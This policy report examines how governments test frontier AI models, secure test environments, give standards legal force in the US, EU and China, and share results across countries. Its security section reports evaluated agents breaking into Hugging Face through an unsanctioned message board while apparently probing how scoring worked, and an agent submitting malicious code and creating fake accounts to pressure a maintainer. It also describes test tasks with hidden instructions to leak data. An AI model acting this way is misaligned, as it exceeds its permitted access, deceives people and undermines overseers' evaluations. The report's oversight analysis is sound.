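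Capacity is a more practical objection. Suppose developers release 30 covered models a year and a full assessment takes one team three weeks. Two teams that each work 45 weeks a year could just complete the 90 weeks of work, with no time for retests or new exercises. One large incident would create a queue, and if testing were compulsory, models in the queue could not be released. A law that requires testing therefore needs a time limit for the testers and a rule for what happens if they exceed it. Automatic approval would reward developers for cooperating slowly, so the time limit should start only once the testers have full access.

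Congress would also have to change the administration's approach. When the White House announced its accord with developers on 29 September, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### Security standards for the testers

Tests of dangerous capabilities can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, which investigated independently, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

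In the same month, the British institute discovered an incident in its own cyber tests. It had given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they used it against people uninvolved in the test. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported 19 such actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the worst case, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) quotes the institute's description of the behaviour as "novel and potentially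 deceptive".

The institute published a report in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It made three changes before resuming, which it describes in the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

- It tightened controls on internet access.
- It began to monitor evaluations in real time, as they run.
- It reassessed the design of its evaluations and of the environments in which they take place.

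The National Cyber Security Centre supported this work. On 1 October, the institute announced that it could resume most of its evaluations and said the changes were one phase of a longer effort. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Each of the changes has a drawback. Tests are most realistic when the model has the same tools as an attacker, including the internet. Testers can instead build copies of common websites and services inside a closed network, but this takes a lot of work and may show the model that it is in a test. Monitoring prevents harm only if it catches a harmful action before the agent completes it, so the most dangerous actions should need approval first. Testers also cannot rely on bad behaviour being rare. If one run in 500 includes an attack on a real system, a programme of 2,000 independent runs has a 98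 per cent chance of at least one such attack.

The other reason for security standards is theft. Congressional researchers warn that concentrating sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target. If five organisations each hold a copy of a model's weights and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing it, the chance that at least one will do so is almost 10 per cent. The protection a tester needs depends on what it holds:

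| What the tester holds | What a thief could do | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access through the developer's servers | Little more than any customer | Good basic security |
| Access with safeguards switched off | Misuse the model until the developer closes the account | Named users, short-lived passwords and logs kept by the developer |
| A copy of the weights | Use the model permanently | The same security level as the developer |
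| Secret exercises and working exploits | Train models on the test, or carry out attacks | Isolated storage and a record of who opens each file |

Most tests do not require a copy of the model's weights, so the simplest way to protect the weights is to leave them with the developer. Testers can then connect to a version of the model that runs without safeguards on the developer's servers, but the developer can see the test exercises. If the exercises are secret, both sides could use a closed system that neither controls alone, or the government could test a copy of the model in a facility that meets the required security level.

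A regulator should apply the same rules to developers' own tests, since the attack on Hugging Face began during one. It could require every organisation that tests cyber agents to block internet access by default, have someone on duty who can stop a run, and report escapes and near misses within a few days. The British government is studying how to identify and report near misses. A country that relies on a single institute should also arrange for another laboratory to take over urgent work. Otherwise, a pause like the one in August can leave it without high-risk tests just as new models arrive.

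### What a small state can do

Most governments will never have a staff like the British institute's. France's INESIA recommends asking who will use a result and what it would change, and for these governments those questions rule out much of the possible work.

Suppose a country has six testers and no frontier developer. If the British or American institutes have already published a result on how well the latest American model attacks company networks, the testers can read it in an afternoon and warn hospitals and power companies. Repeating the test could take them half a year, their government has no authority over the security of the weights, and the model will probably be available to its citizens whatever the score. The testers should therefore repeat it only if they have a specific reason to doubt the published result.

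The same six people could learn much more by testing the AI products their own government plans to buy. If a ministry wants an agent to help decide who receives welfare benefits, it can cancel the purchase or change the contract when the agent tests poorly. Foreign institutes are unlikely to test that agent with local forms, laws and databases. They may also not check whether a model's safeguards work in the national language. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that was rare in its training data. The testers could find this out within a few days through an ordinary customer account.

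Testing open-weight models is another good use of limited staff, because nobody can withdraw access to them. UK AISI estimates that each attempt at a network attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 20 attempts would cost less than $1,000 in computing. Building the practice network would cost far more, so a small state should borrow one or share one with its neighbours. It can also use free evaluation software, such as the UK's Inspect, and send one or two testers to work at a larger institute for a year.

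With six people working 44 weeks each, the office has 264 staff-weeks a year. If it keeps a quarter of them free for incidents and training, and a thorough test of a government product takes 12 staff-weeks, it can do about 16 tests a year. With so few tests, the head of the office can ask each ministry beforehand which result would make it cancel or change the purchase, and should turn down any ministry that cannot name one.

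## Giving standards and test results legal force

A ministry can cancel a purchase after a poor test result, but most developers never sell to it. To influence those developers, a government has to attach legal consequences to its standards and tests. It can do so in five main ways, listed here from the weakest, which leaves developers the most choice, to the strongest, which leaves them the least.

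| Route | Who writes the technical content | How fast it can change | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in a public contract | The buyer, usually by citing existing standards | With the next contract | The supplier can lose the contract and owe damages |
| Duty to publish and follow one's own framework | The developer | Whenever the developer chooses | A civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation in California |
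| Code of practice | In the EU, independent experts | In about a year | None for leaving the code, but fines for breaking the law behind it |
| Harmonised standard | Private standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | Over several years | The company loses the presumption of conformity and must prove compliance another way |
| Numerical test | In China, a state-run standards committee | In one to two years | The service cannot register, so it cannot launch |

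### Conditions in public contracts

A buyer can make any standard binding by naming it in a contract. This usually needs no new law, and the buyer can ask for different evidence in the next contract. Buyers can also demand things that a regulator would struggle to impose on a whole market, such as independent attacks on the installed product.

The US Congress used this route for AI security in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks such as theft, tampering and compromised suppliers, and build on existing rules, including NIST's security publications and the department's own certification scheme for contractors. A supplier that breaks a security clause in its contract can lose the contract. If it lied about meeting the clause, the government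 can recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act.

The weakness is that a developer can decline to sell. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, of which $200 million comes from defence contracts. If the required security costs $300 million a year, the company would save money by giving up the contracts.

A supplier could also protect the military's copy of a model well without improving the security of its commercial copy. Both copies contain the same weights, so a thief would take the commercial one. A security clause for a frontier model should therefore cover every copy of the weights, including those the government never uses.

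### A duty to follow one's own framework

California leaves the technical content to the developer. Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, when they take protective measures, how they secure unreleased weights and how they use outside testers. They must also describe how they take national and international standards into account, but they do not have to adopt any. They can change the framework at any time but must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

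The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties.

The law is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Lawfare, that bill would have required third-party audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that legislators also dropped a provision letting the Attorney General make detailed rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the result "very light-touch".

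Under such a law, a company takes on more legal risk the more it promises. Suppose company A writes that it will withhold any model that completes half of a set of cyberattack exercises, while company B writes that it will "carefully consider" the results. If both then release a model that completes 60 per cent, only company A has broken the law, and its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording for the next version of its commitment.

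The other problem is verifying compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but employees can report only what they happen to see.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, is more favourable. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early could entrench policies that don't work and acting too late could leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 reduces the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), an earlier Carnegie commentary, also treats the law mainly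 as a source of evidence.

The two assessments agree more than they seem to, since the Carnegie report also recommends that California strengthen its evaluation system and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The report leaves the state several choices, and the most important may be how detailed a framework must be. An investigator can check whether a company followed its framework if the framework names the test, the computing budget, the score and the action that follows. For example, a company could commit that if a model completes half of its network exercises with 50 million tokens per attempt, the company will keep it off the market until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work.

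The Carnegie report says that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. It also raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer can probably write one framework for all three states, but will have to organise its incident reporting around the shortest deadline.

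### Article 55 and the EU Code of Practice

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

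No European standard contains such protocols yet, so the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The EU's Code, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the few companies that Article 55 covers. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code in about ten months, with comments from nearly a thousand participants.

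Appendix 3 of that chapter sets out how signatories must test. It has three main criteria for quality:

- Internal validity means that the result is sound for the conditions tested. Signatories can support it with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the model has not seen the answers.
- External validity means that the result also holds outside the test, for instance on networks with active defenders.
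- Reproducibility means that someone else can get a consistent result with the same method, data and settings.

The appendix also covers elicitation, tests of safeguards and the testing team's resources. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early enough and found nobody qualified.

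Appendix 3 does not require a particular benchmark, number of exercises or pass mark. This lets testers adopt better methods without waiting for a new text, but two companies could both follow the appendix, test equally capable models and report quite different scores. The best practice documents from NIST and the international network could narrow the difference if the AI Office said it expected signatories to follow them.

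Other parts of the Code also leave room for interpretation. In October 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) had to explain how companies should divide responsibility for risk. The study separates four roles (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that this management works) and provides a checklist for assigning them.

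Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission can take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign has to show by other adequate means that it meets Article 55. The Commission's guidelines help with this, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

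### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported on the day the change took effect. The Commission can now:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so;
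- order a provider to comply or reduce a risk;
- restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it;
- impose fines.

RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. Under Article 101 of the Act, the higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Small developers can be fined a much larger share of their turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the limit is €15 million, or 15 per cent.

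The Commission has started with the mildest of these powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

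In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, call on the Commission to go further and use all its powers if necessary, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. This second request seems more urgent, because the Commission will find it hard to defend a fine in court if it can't tell whether the reported score behind it is right.

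### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

A harmonised standard is stronger than a code because it shifts the burden of proof. The Commission first asks a recognised standards body to write it. A committee drafts the text, the public can comment, and the national members vote. The Commission then checks the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity.

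EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards regulatory compliance.

But EN 18286 does not help a frontier developer meet Article 55. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the standard is primarily intended for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who receives welfare benefits.

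ISO/IEC 42001 is not an acceptable substitute for EN 18286 either. The European Commission, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, said it had examined ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it for this purpose because the standard treats risk differently and its management system has a different overall aim. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore not enough to prove that a supplier complies with the AI Act's quality management rules.

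The law allows standards for general-purpose models, but they are still a long way off. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity can cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. However, the Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC covers only the rules for high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

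The delay is inconvenient for companies but probably sensible. Once the Commission has cited a standard, it cannot simply ignore a company's compliance with it. If a member state or the European Parliament objects, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation, but this takes time. If the standard contained a poor test of hacking ability, dangerous models could be presumed to conform while officials argued about it. The Code can serve until test methods are good enough to justify that presumption.

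### China's numerical tests

China has gone furthest in specifying the test scores a generative AI service must reach. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the technical document TC260-003. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of particular services, such as accuracy in medical advice. It also sets pass rates and minimum sizes for test banks and samples.

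| What the provider checks | Minimum amount | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 questions in the bank, 1,000 drawn at random | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 in the bank, 300 drawn | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
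| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, keeps the main figures for test banks and pass rates. The "T" in its name marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. Its practical force comes from separate 2023 rules, which require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion. Officials use the standard to judge applications, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to get its chatbot registered. The authorities can also order a provider to correct faults or suspend its service.

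The test has several strengths. A company knows before it applies what score it needs, and an official needs little training to compare a score with a pass mark. A sample of 1,000 questions is also fairly precise. A model that would answer 88 per cent of all such questions acceptably has only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching the 90 per cent pass mark, and one that would answer 92 per cent acceptably has about a 1 per cent chance of failing.

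It is also a good idea to test both whether a model refuses the questions it should refuse and whether it answers the ones it should answer, because a model that refused everything would pass the first test but fail the second. The second test includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

An overall pass rate can still hide a complete failure on one risk. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups. If a model gave unacceptable answers to all 50 questions on one of these risks and acceptable answers to the other 1,950, it would score 97.5 per cent. A separate minimum pass rate for each risk would reveal this failure, although testers would need more questions per risk to measure each rate reliably.

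The provider also compiles its own question bank, so it can choose easy questions or train the model on similar ones. Local officials can reduce this problem by asking their own questions before approving a service.

The biggest gap for national security is that the test measures a service's outputs rather than the model's capabilities. Under TC260-003, providers should watch for long-term risks, including help with malware and biological or chemical weapons, but the document sets no test for them. A refusal rate would be a poor substitute, because someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards that make it refuse.

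A government copying the Chinese approach could adopt China's sample sizes for testing consumer chatbots, and its checks that they refuse the questions they should refuse and answer the ones they should answer. It should be much slower to write a pass mark for dangerous capabilities into law, because the mark would lose its meaning each time testers replaced outdated exercises.

### One model in three jurisdictions

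Suppose a company has trained a model large enough to meet every compute threshold and earns enough revenue to meet California's test. On a practice network, the model completes an entire attack without human help in six out of ten attempts. The company has signed the EU Code and wants to offer the model to the public in the EU, California and China.

**In the EU**, cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The company must compare the result with the risk levels in its own framework, test whether its safeguards hold and bring in outside evaluators, subject to the exceptions in Appendix 3. It must also protect the weights according to its Security Goal. It may release the model only if it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report explaining why, normally by the day of release.

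The company does not need approval before releasing the model, so customers may start using it while officials are still reading the report. Officials can then ask questions, run their own tests or order restrictions. After release, the company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

**In California**, the company must do whatever its framework promises for a model like this. It must also publish its risk summary and may not make materially false or misleading statements about the danger. If the framework allows the release, the law does not prevent it. The test result alone does not count as a critical safety incident. If one occurs later, the company normally has 15 days to report it to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

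SB 53 leaves a gap in its coverage of cyberattacks. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes them only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight and they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model in the example might qualify. A model that made a criminal group ten times faster but always needed a person to direct it probably would not, even though it could do as much harm. Separately, the federal government might ask for early access under the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

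**In China**, the company must complete the security assessment, pass the content tests and register the service. None of the required figures depends on the network attack, and the standard does not require the company to report that result. China's Cybersecurity Law forbids supplying tools made specifically for breaking into networks, but a general-purpose model would probably not fit that description. If the company kept the model for internal use, the 2023 rules on public services would not apply.

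If the model improves and completes nine attacks out of ten instead of six, the consequences in the EU and California depend mainly on whether the company's own framework treats the two scores differently. In China, the content tests give the same result as before. A regulator that wants the higher score to trigger a stricter duty has to write that into law, along with a rule for unclear results.

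### Private bodies and public law

Giving a standard legal force also gives power to whoever wrote it. The Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in its 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*. Yet the public cannot read the minutes of the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards, or find out who employs its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained in 2025 that private organisations were writing rules for AI without enough openness.

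The objection is strongest where a standard requires a choice between values. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that standards bodies have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. For a system that screens welfare applications, someone must decide how many eligible people it may wrongly reject. Engineers can measure how many it rejects, but they have no special authority to set that limit.

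In its reply, the European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". It considers companies' active participation reasonable because they are also the main users of the standards. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers. A review of all the drafts in February 2025 found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, but it can refuse to cite a standard and, under the Act, issue its own specifications instead.

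The Commission also disputes that industry dominates. It cites a survey that found civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Outsiders can't check this figure, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The complainant wanted consultants to name their clients, because an independent consultant might be working for a large AI company.

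Money also affects who can take part. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, to fund all their work on standards. AI is only a small part of that work, so each organisation can afford few AI specialists. A large AI company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, and her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission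 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public.

Drafting security standards requires technical experts. Few parliaments have members who could specify how to measure a model's resistance to prompt injection, and a law containing such details would soon be out of date. But the argument from expertise does not justify secrecy, because disclosing who employs the experts does not reduce what they know. For comparison, the EU Code of Practice is highly technical and was still finished within a year, even though several drafts were published for comment.

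The Commission gives two further reasons for keeping documents closed: draft standards have no legal effect until it cites them, and releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. The first reason makes legal sense but offers little practical reassurance, because the committee has already made its choices by the time the Commission cites a standard. The second could justify withholding the full text of a draft, but hardly a list of members and their employers.

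Experts from competing companies may speak less freely if the public can read everything they say. The committee could therefore publish minutes that record the main options, the objections and the reasons for each decision, without saying who said what. The Commission could require such minutes in its next standardisation request. For tests of general-purpose models, the Commission could also set the acceptable level of risk itself, in a public document, and ask the committee only how to measure that risk.

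## Getting test results accepted in other countries

A company that offers one model in thirty countries could eventually have to give evidence about the model to thirty authorities. If a thorough cyber evaluation takes one team three weeks, thirty separate evaluations would take 90 team-weeks and mostly measure the same thing. Authorities could avoid much of this work by accepting each other's results, but they first need to know how to interpret a foreign result.

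### Four degrees of alignment

Governments can align their rules in four ways, from the loosest to the tightest:

- **Shared vocabulary:** officials mean the same thing by the same term. ISO/IEC 22989, a standard from 2022, defines many of the basic terms in AI.
- **Shared method:** laboratories run and grade tests in the same way.
- **Acceptance of results:** an authority relies on a foreign test report instead of repeating the test.
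- **Identical thresholds:** the same score triggers the same legal duty everywhere.

Regulators save a lot of work when they accept test results from other countries. To do this, they need a shared vocabulary and a shared method, but they rarely need identical thresholds. For example, police across Europe measure the alcohol in a driver's blood in much the same way, though the usual limit is 0.5 grams per litre in France, 0.2 in Sweden and zero in the Czech Republic.

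The same approach could work for AI. Suppose a model completes 62 per cent of a set of cyberattack exercises, with a confidence interval from 57 to 67 per cent. It would need SL4 protection in a country that sets the threshold at 50 per cent, but not in one that sets it at 70 per cent. Both countries can use the same test report, and they may have good reasons to set different thresholds, for instance if one country's hospitals run much older software.

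This reasoning fails when one country's limit decides the outcome for everyone. Thieves will copy a model's weights wherever protection is weakest, and once a developer publishes them in one country, people everywhere can download them. Governments therefore have good reason to agree on common minimum rules for storing and releasing weights.

Many governments have not yet set a threshold that they could align with others. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and none outside the EU requires model developers to carry out evaluations. A shared testing method would still help these governments, because they could use test results from other countries when they buy AI products or warn companies about new risks.

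### Three rounds of joint testing

The international network of testing institutes has run three joint exercises to find out how far its members can share a method.

| | Pilot, late 2024 | Languages, early 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and UK | The same nine |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
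| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking |
| Main source of differences | Software settings and prompts | Translation and grading | Translation, grading, model settings and faulty tasks |

The pilot produced the clearest comparison between laboratories. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore measured accuracy of 89.9 per cent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4. The institutes then compared their code and logs, and traced the differences to how the software picked out the final answer and how much text the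 model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

Testers in the UK, Singapore and the US found a larger gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The UK's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the US's 82.7. The scores differed because of method, not error. The American testers had spent extra time improving their prompts and let the model reason before answering, while the others gave it basic instructions. The British and American institutes each reported an uncertainty of less than half a point, but those figures didn't cover differences in method between laboratories, and the two scores were about nine points apart. If a law had set a threshold of 80, only the American result would have exceeded it.

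*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise on languages. Singapore ran the main tests, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. On average, human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

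A language model also graded the answers. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of those in Telugu, an Indian language, but on no more than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages. The most common reason was that the model being tested gave a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway, and the automatic grader often accepted such answers. Two countries that use the same automatic grader in different languages may therefore get results that they can't compare.

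### The 2025 exercise on agents

The July 2025 exercise is the most relevant to regulators because it tested agents, which can act on their own. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest the members had run. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the exercise aimed to improve test methods, not to rank models.

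Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks. Two agents each received 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to leak private data. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not do real damage.

An agent passed if it refused a malicious task or completed a harmless one safely. The larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average (33 to 57 per cent, depending on the language), and the smaller one passed 23 per cent (14 to 35 per cent). Each figure comes from a single run, and a difference of 2 percentage points is only about three tasks.

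Several problems made it hard to compare results across languages. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the corresponding tool, so the tool failed. Human graders disagreed about what was harmful, for instance whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The two language models used as graders did worse than in the previous exercise. Depending on the language, one model's grades differed from the human graders' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent.

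The Farsi results show how a safety score can mislead. The smaller model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian institute, which analysed these results, suspects that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The UK led the hacking tests. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran them, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. The three testers gave two openly released models 79 fairly easy exercises from a benchmark called InterCode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. They all started from the same settings, including ten attempts at each exercise and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

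| What changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest effect: 57 to 68% on InterCode, but 8 to 11% on Cybench |
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | One model's InterCode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings; the other's hardly changed |
| Token limit, raised to 5 million | Almost none |
| Wording of the prompt | No significant effect |
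| Removal of one tool | A slight fall, as the models mostly found another way to do the same thing |

In the pilot, prompts could make a difference of nine points, but in 2025 they made little difference. The token limit also mattered little in 2025, but newer models have solved some cyber tasks only with 50 million tokens. Laboratories therefore can't agree on a permanent list of settings that matter. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before each full evaluation, a procedure laboratories can share even when the best settings differ.

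Some of the exercises were faulty. One required a file from the internet that the test computers could not reach, so both models failed it every time. The instructions for another gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. If every laboratory uses the same faulty exercise, they will all get similar but incorrect scores.

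The written report's list of key findings names the wrong model as the one affected by the temperature setting, contradicting the detailed results. A regulator who read only the summary would have adjusted the settings for the wrong model. Authorities that accept foreign reports will need staff who can check them.

### How other fields accept foreign results

Three long-standing arrangements show what acceptance requires.

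The Common Criteria are a standard for testing the security of IT products, such as firewalls and smart cards. In 1998 five countries agreed to recognise each other's certificates, and about thirty now take part. A licensed laboratory tests the product, a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other members accept it. The members share a detailed test method and periodically check each other's certification bodies. Until 2014 they accepted certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. They now accept them only up to the second, unless the laboratory tested the product against requirements that members wrote together for that type of product.

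The laboratory accreditation agreement run by ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, has been in force since 2001. National accreditation bodies evaluate each other, then treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A kettle test from an accredited laboratory in South Korea can therefore count the same as one from a laboratory accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. Laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025 and compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. The agreement does not bind governments, so each regulator still decides whether to accept the results.

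Since 1981, OECD member countries have had to accept chemical safety data from other members if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. In one test, a laboratory exposes fish to a chemical for 96 hours and calculates the concentration that kills half of them. Other countries must accept that figure, but each can still decide whether to ban the chemical. National inspectors check the laboratories, partly because American inspectors discovered in the 1970s that some laboratories had faked their studies.

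The OECD system is the best model for AI, because it transfers data and leaves the decision to each government. The Common Criteria transfer a verdict, which is harder to justify when the tests are new. AI testing does not yet meet most of the conditions that these arrangements depend on:

| Condition | State of AI testing |
|---|---|
| A method detailed enough for others to repeat | Partly met for automated benchmarks, but not for agents |
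| Quality rules for laboratories | ISO/IEC 17025 exists, but laboratories lack agreed methods for dangerous capabilities |
| Outside checks on laboratories | No common system for institutes that test frontier models |
| Regular comparisons between laboratories | Three exercises, which mainly studied methods |
| A commitment to accept results | No general agreement |

An authority can accept a foreign AI test result case by case, after reading the report, but should not promise to accept every result in advance. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could move closer to such a promise by testing the same open-weight model once a year with new exercises and publishing each laboratory's score. The comparisons would also show whether laboratories apply the network's grading advice in the same way.

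### One cyber report for three authorities

Suppose an independent laboratory tests a new model on 400 hacking exercises and a practice network, and the developer sends the laboratory's report to the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and the authorities in California.

| Part of the report | Can the authorities reuse it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, tools, settings and budget | As it stands | Nothing |
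| Scores, confidence intervals and rejected passes | As they stand | Nothing |
| Description of the testers | With an addition | Evidence for the EU that they are qualified and independent |
| Tests without safeguards | With an addition | For the EU, tests of whether the safeguards hold |
| Assessment of the risk | With an addition | For California, a public summary and an account of the risks from internal use |
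| Results on classified exercises | No | Permission to share them |
| Deceptive emails written in English | No | Tests in other languages |
| Conclusion that the developer has met the law | No | A decision under each authority's own law |

The British institute could use the report to choose which exercises to repeat and which to add from its own secret collection. It might not be able to tell the EU or California how the model did on the secret exercises, because they could reveal what British intelligence knows about foreign hackers. It could still share a general warning, for example that the model is more dangerous than its public score indicates.

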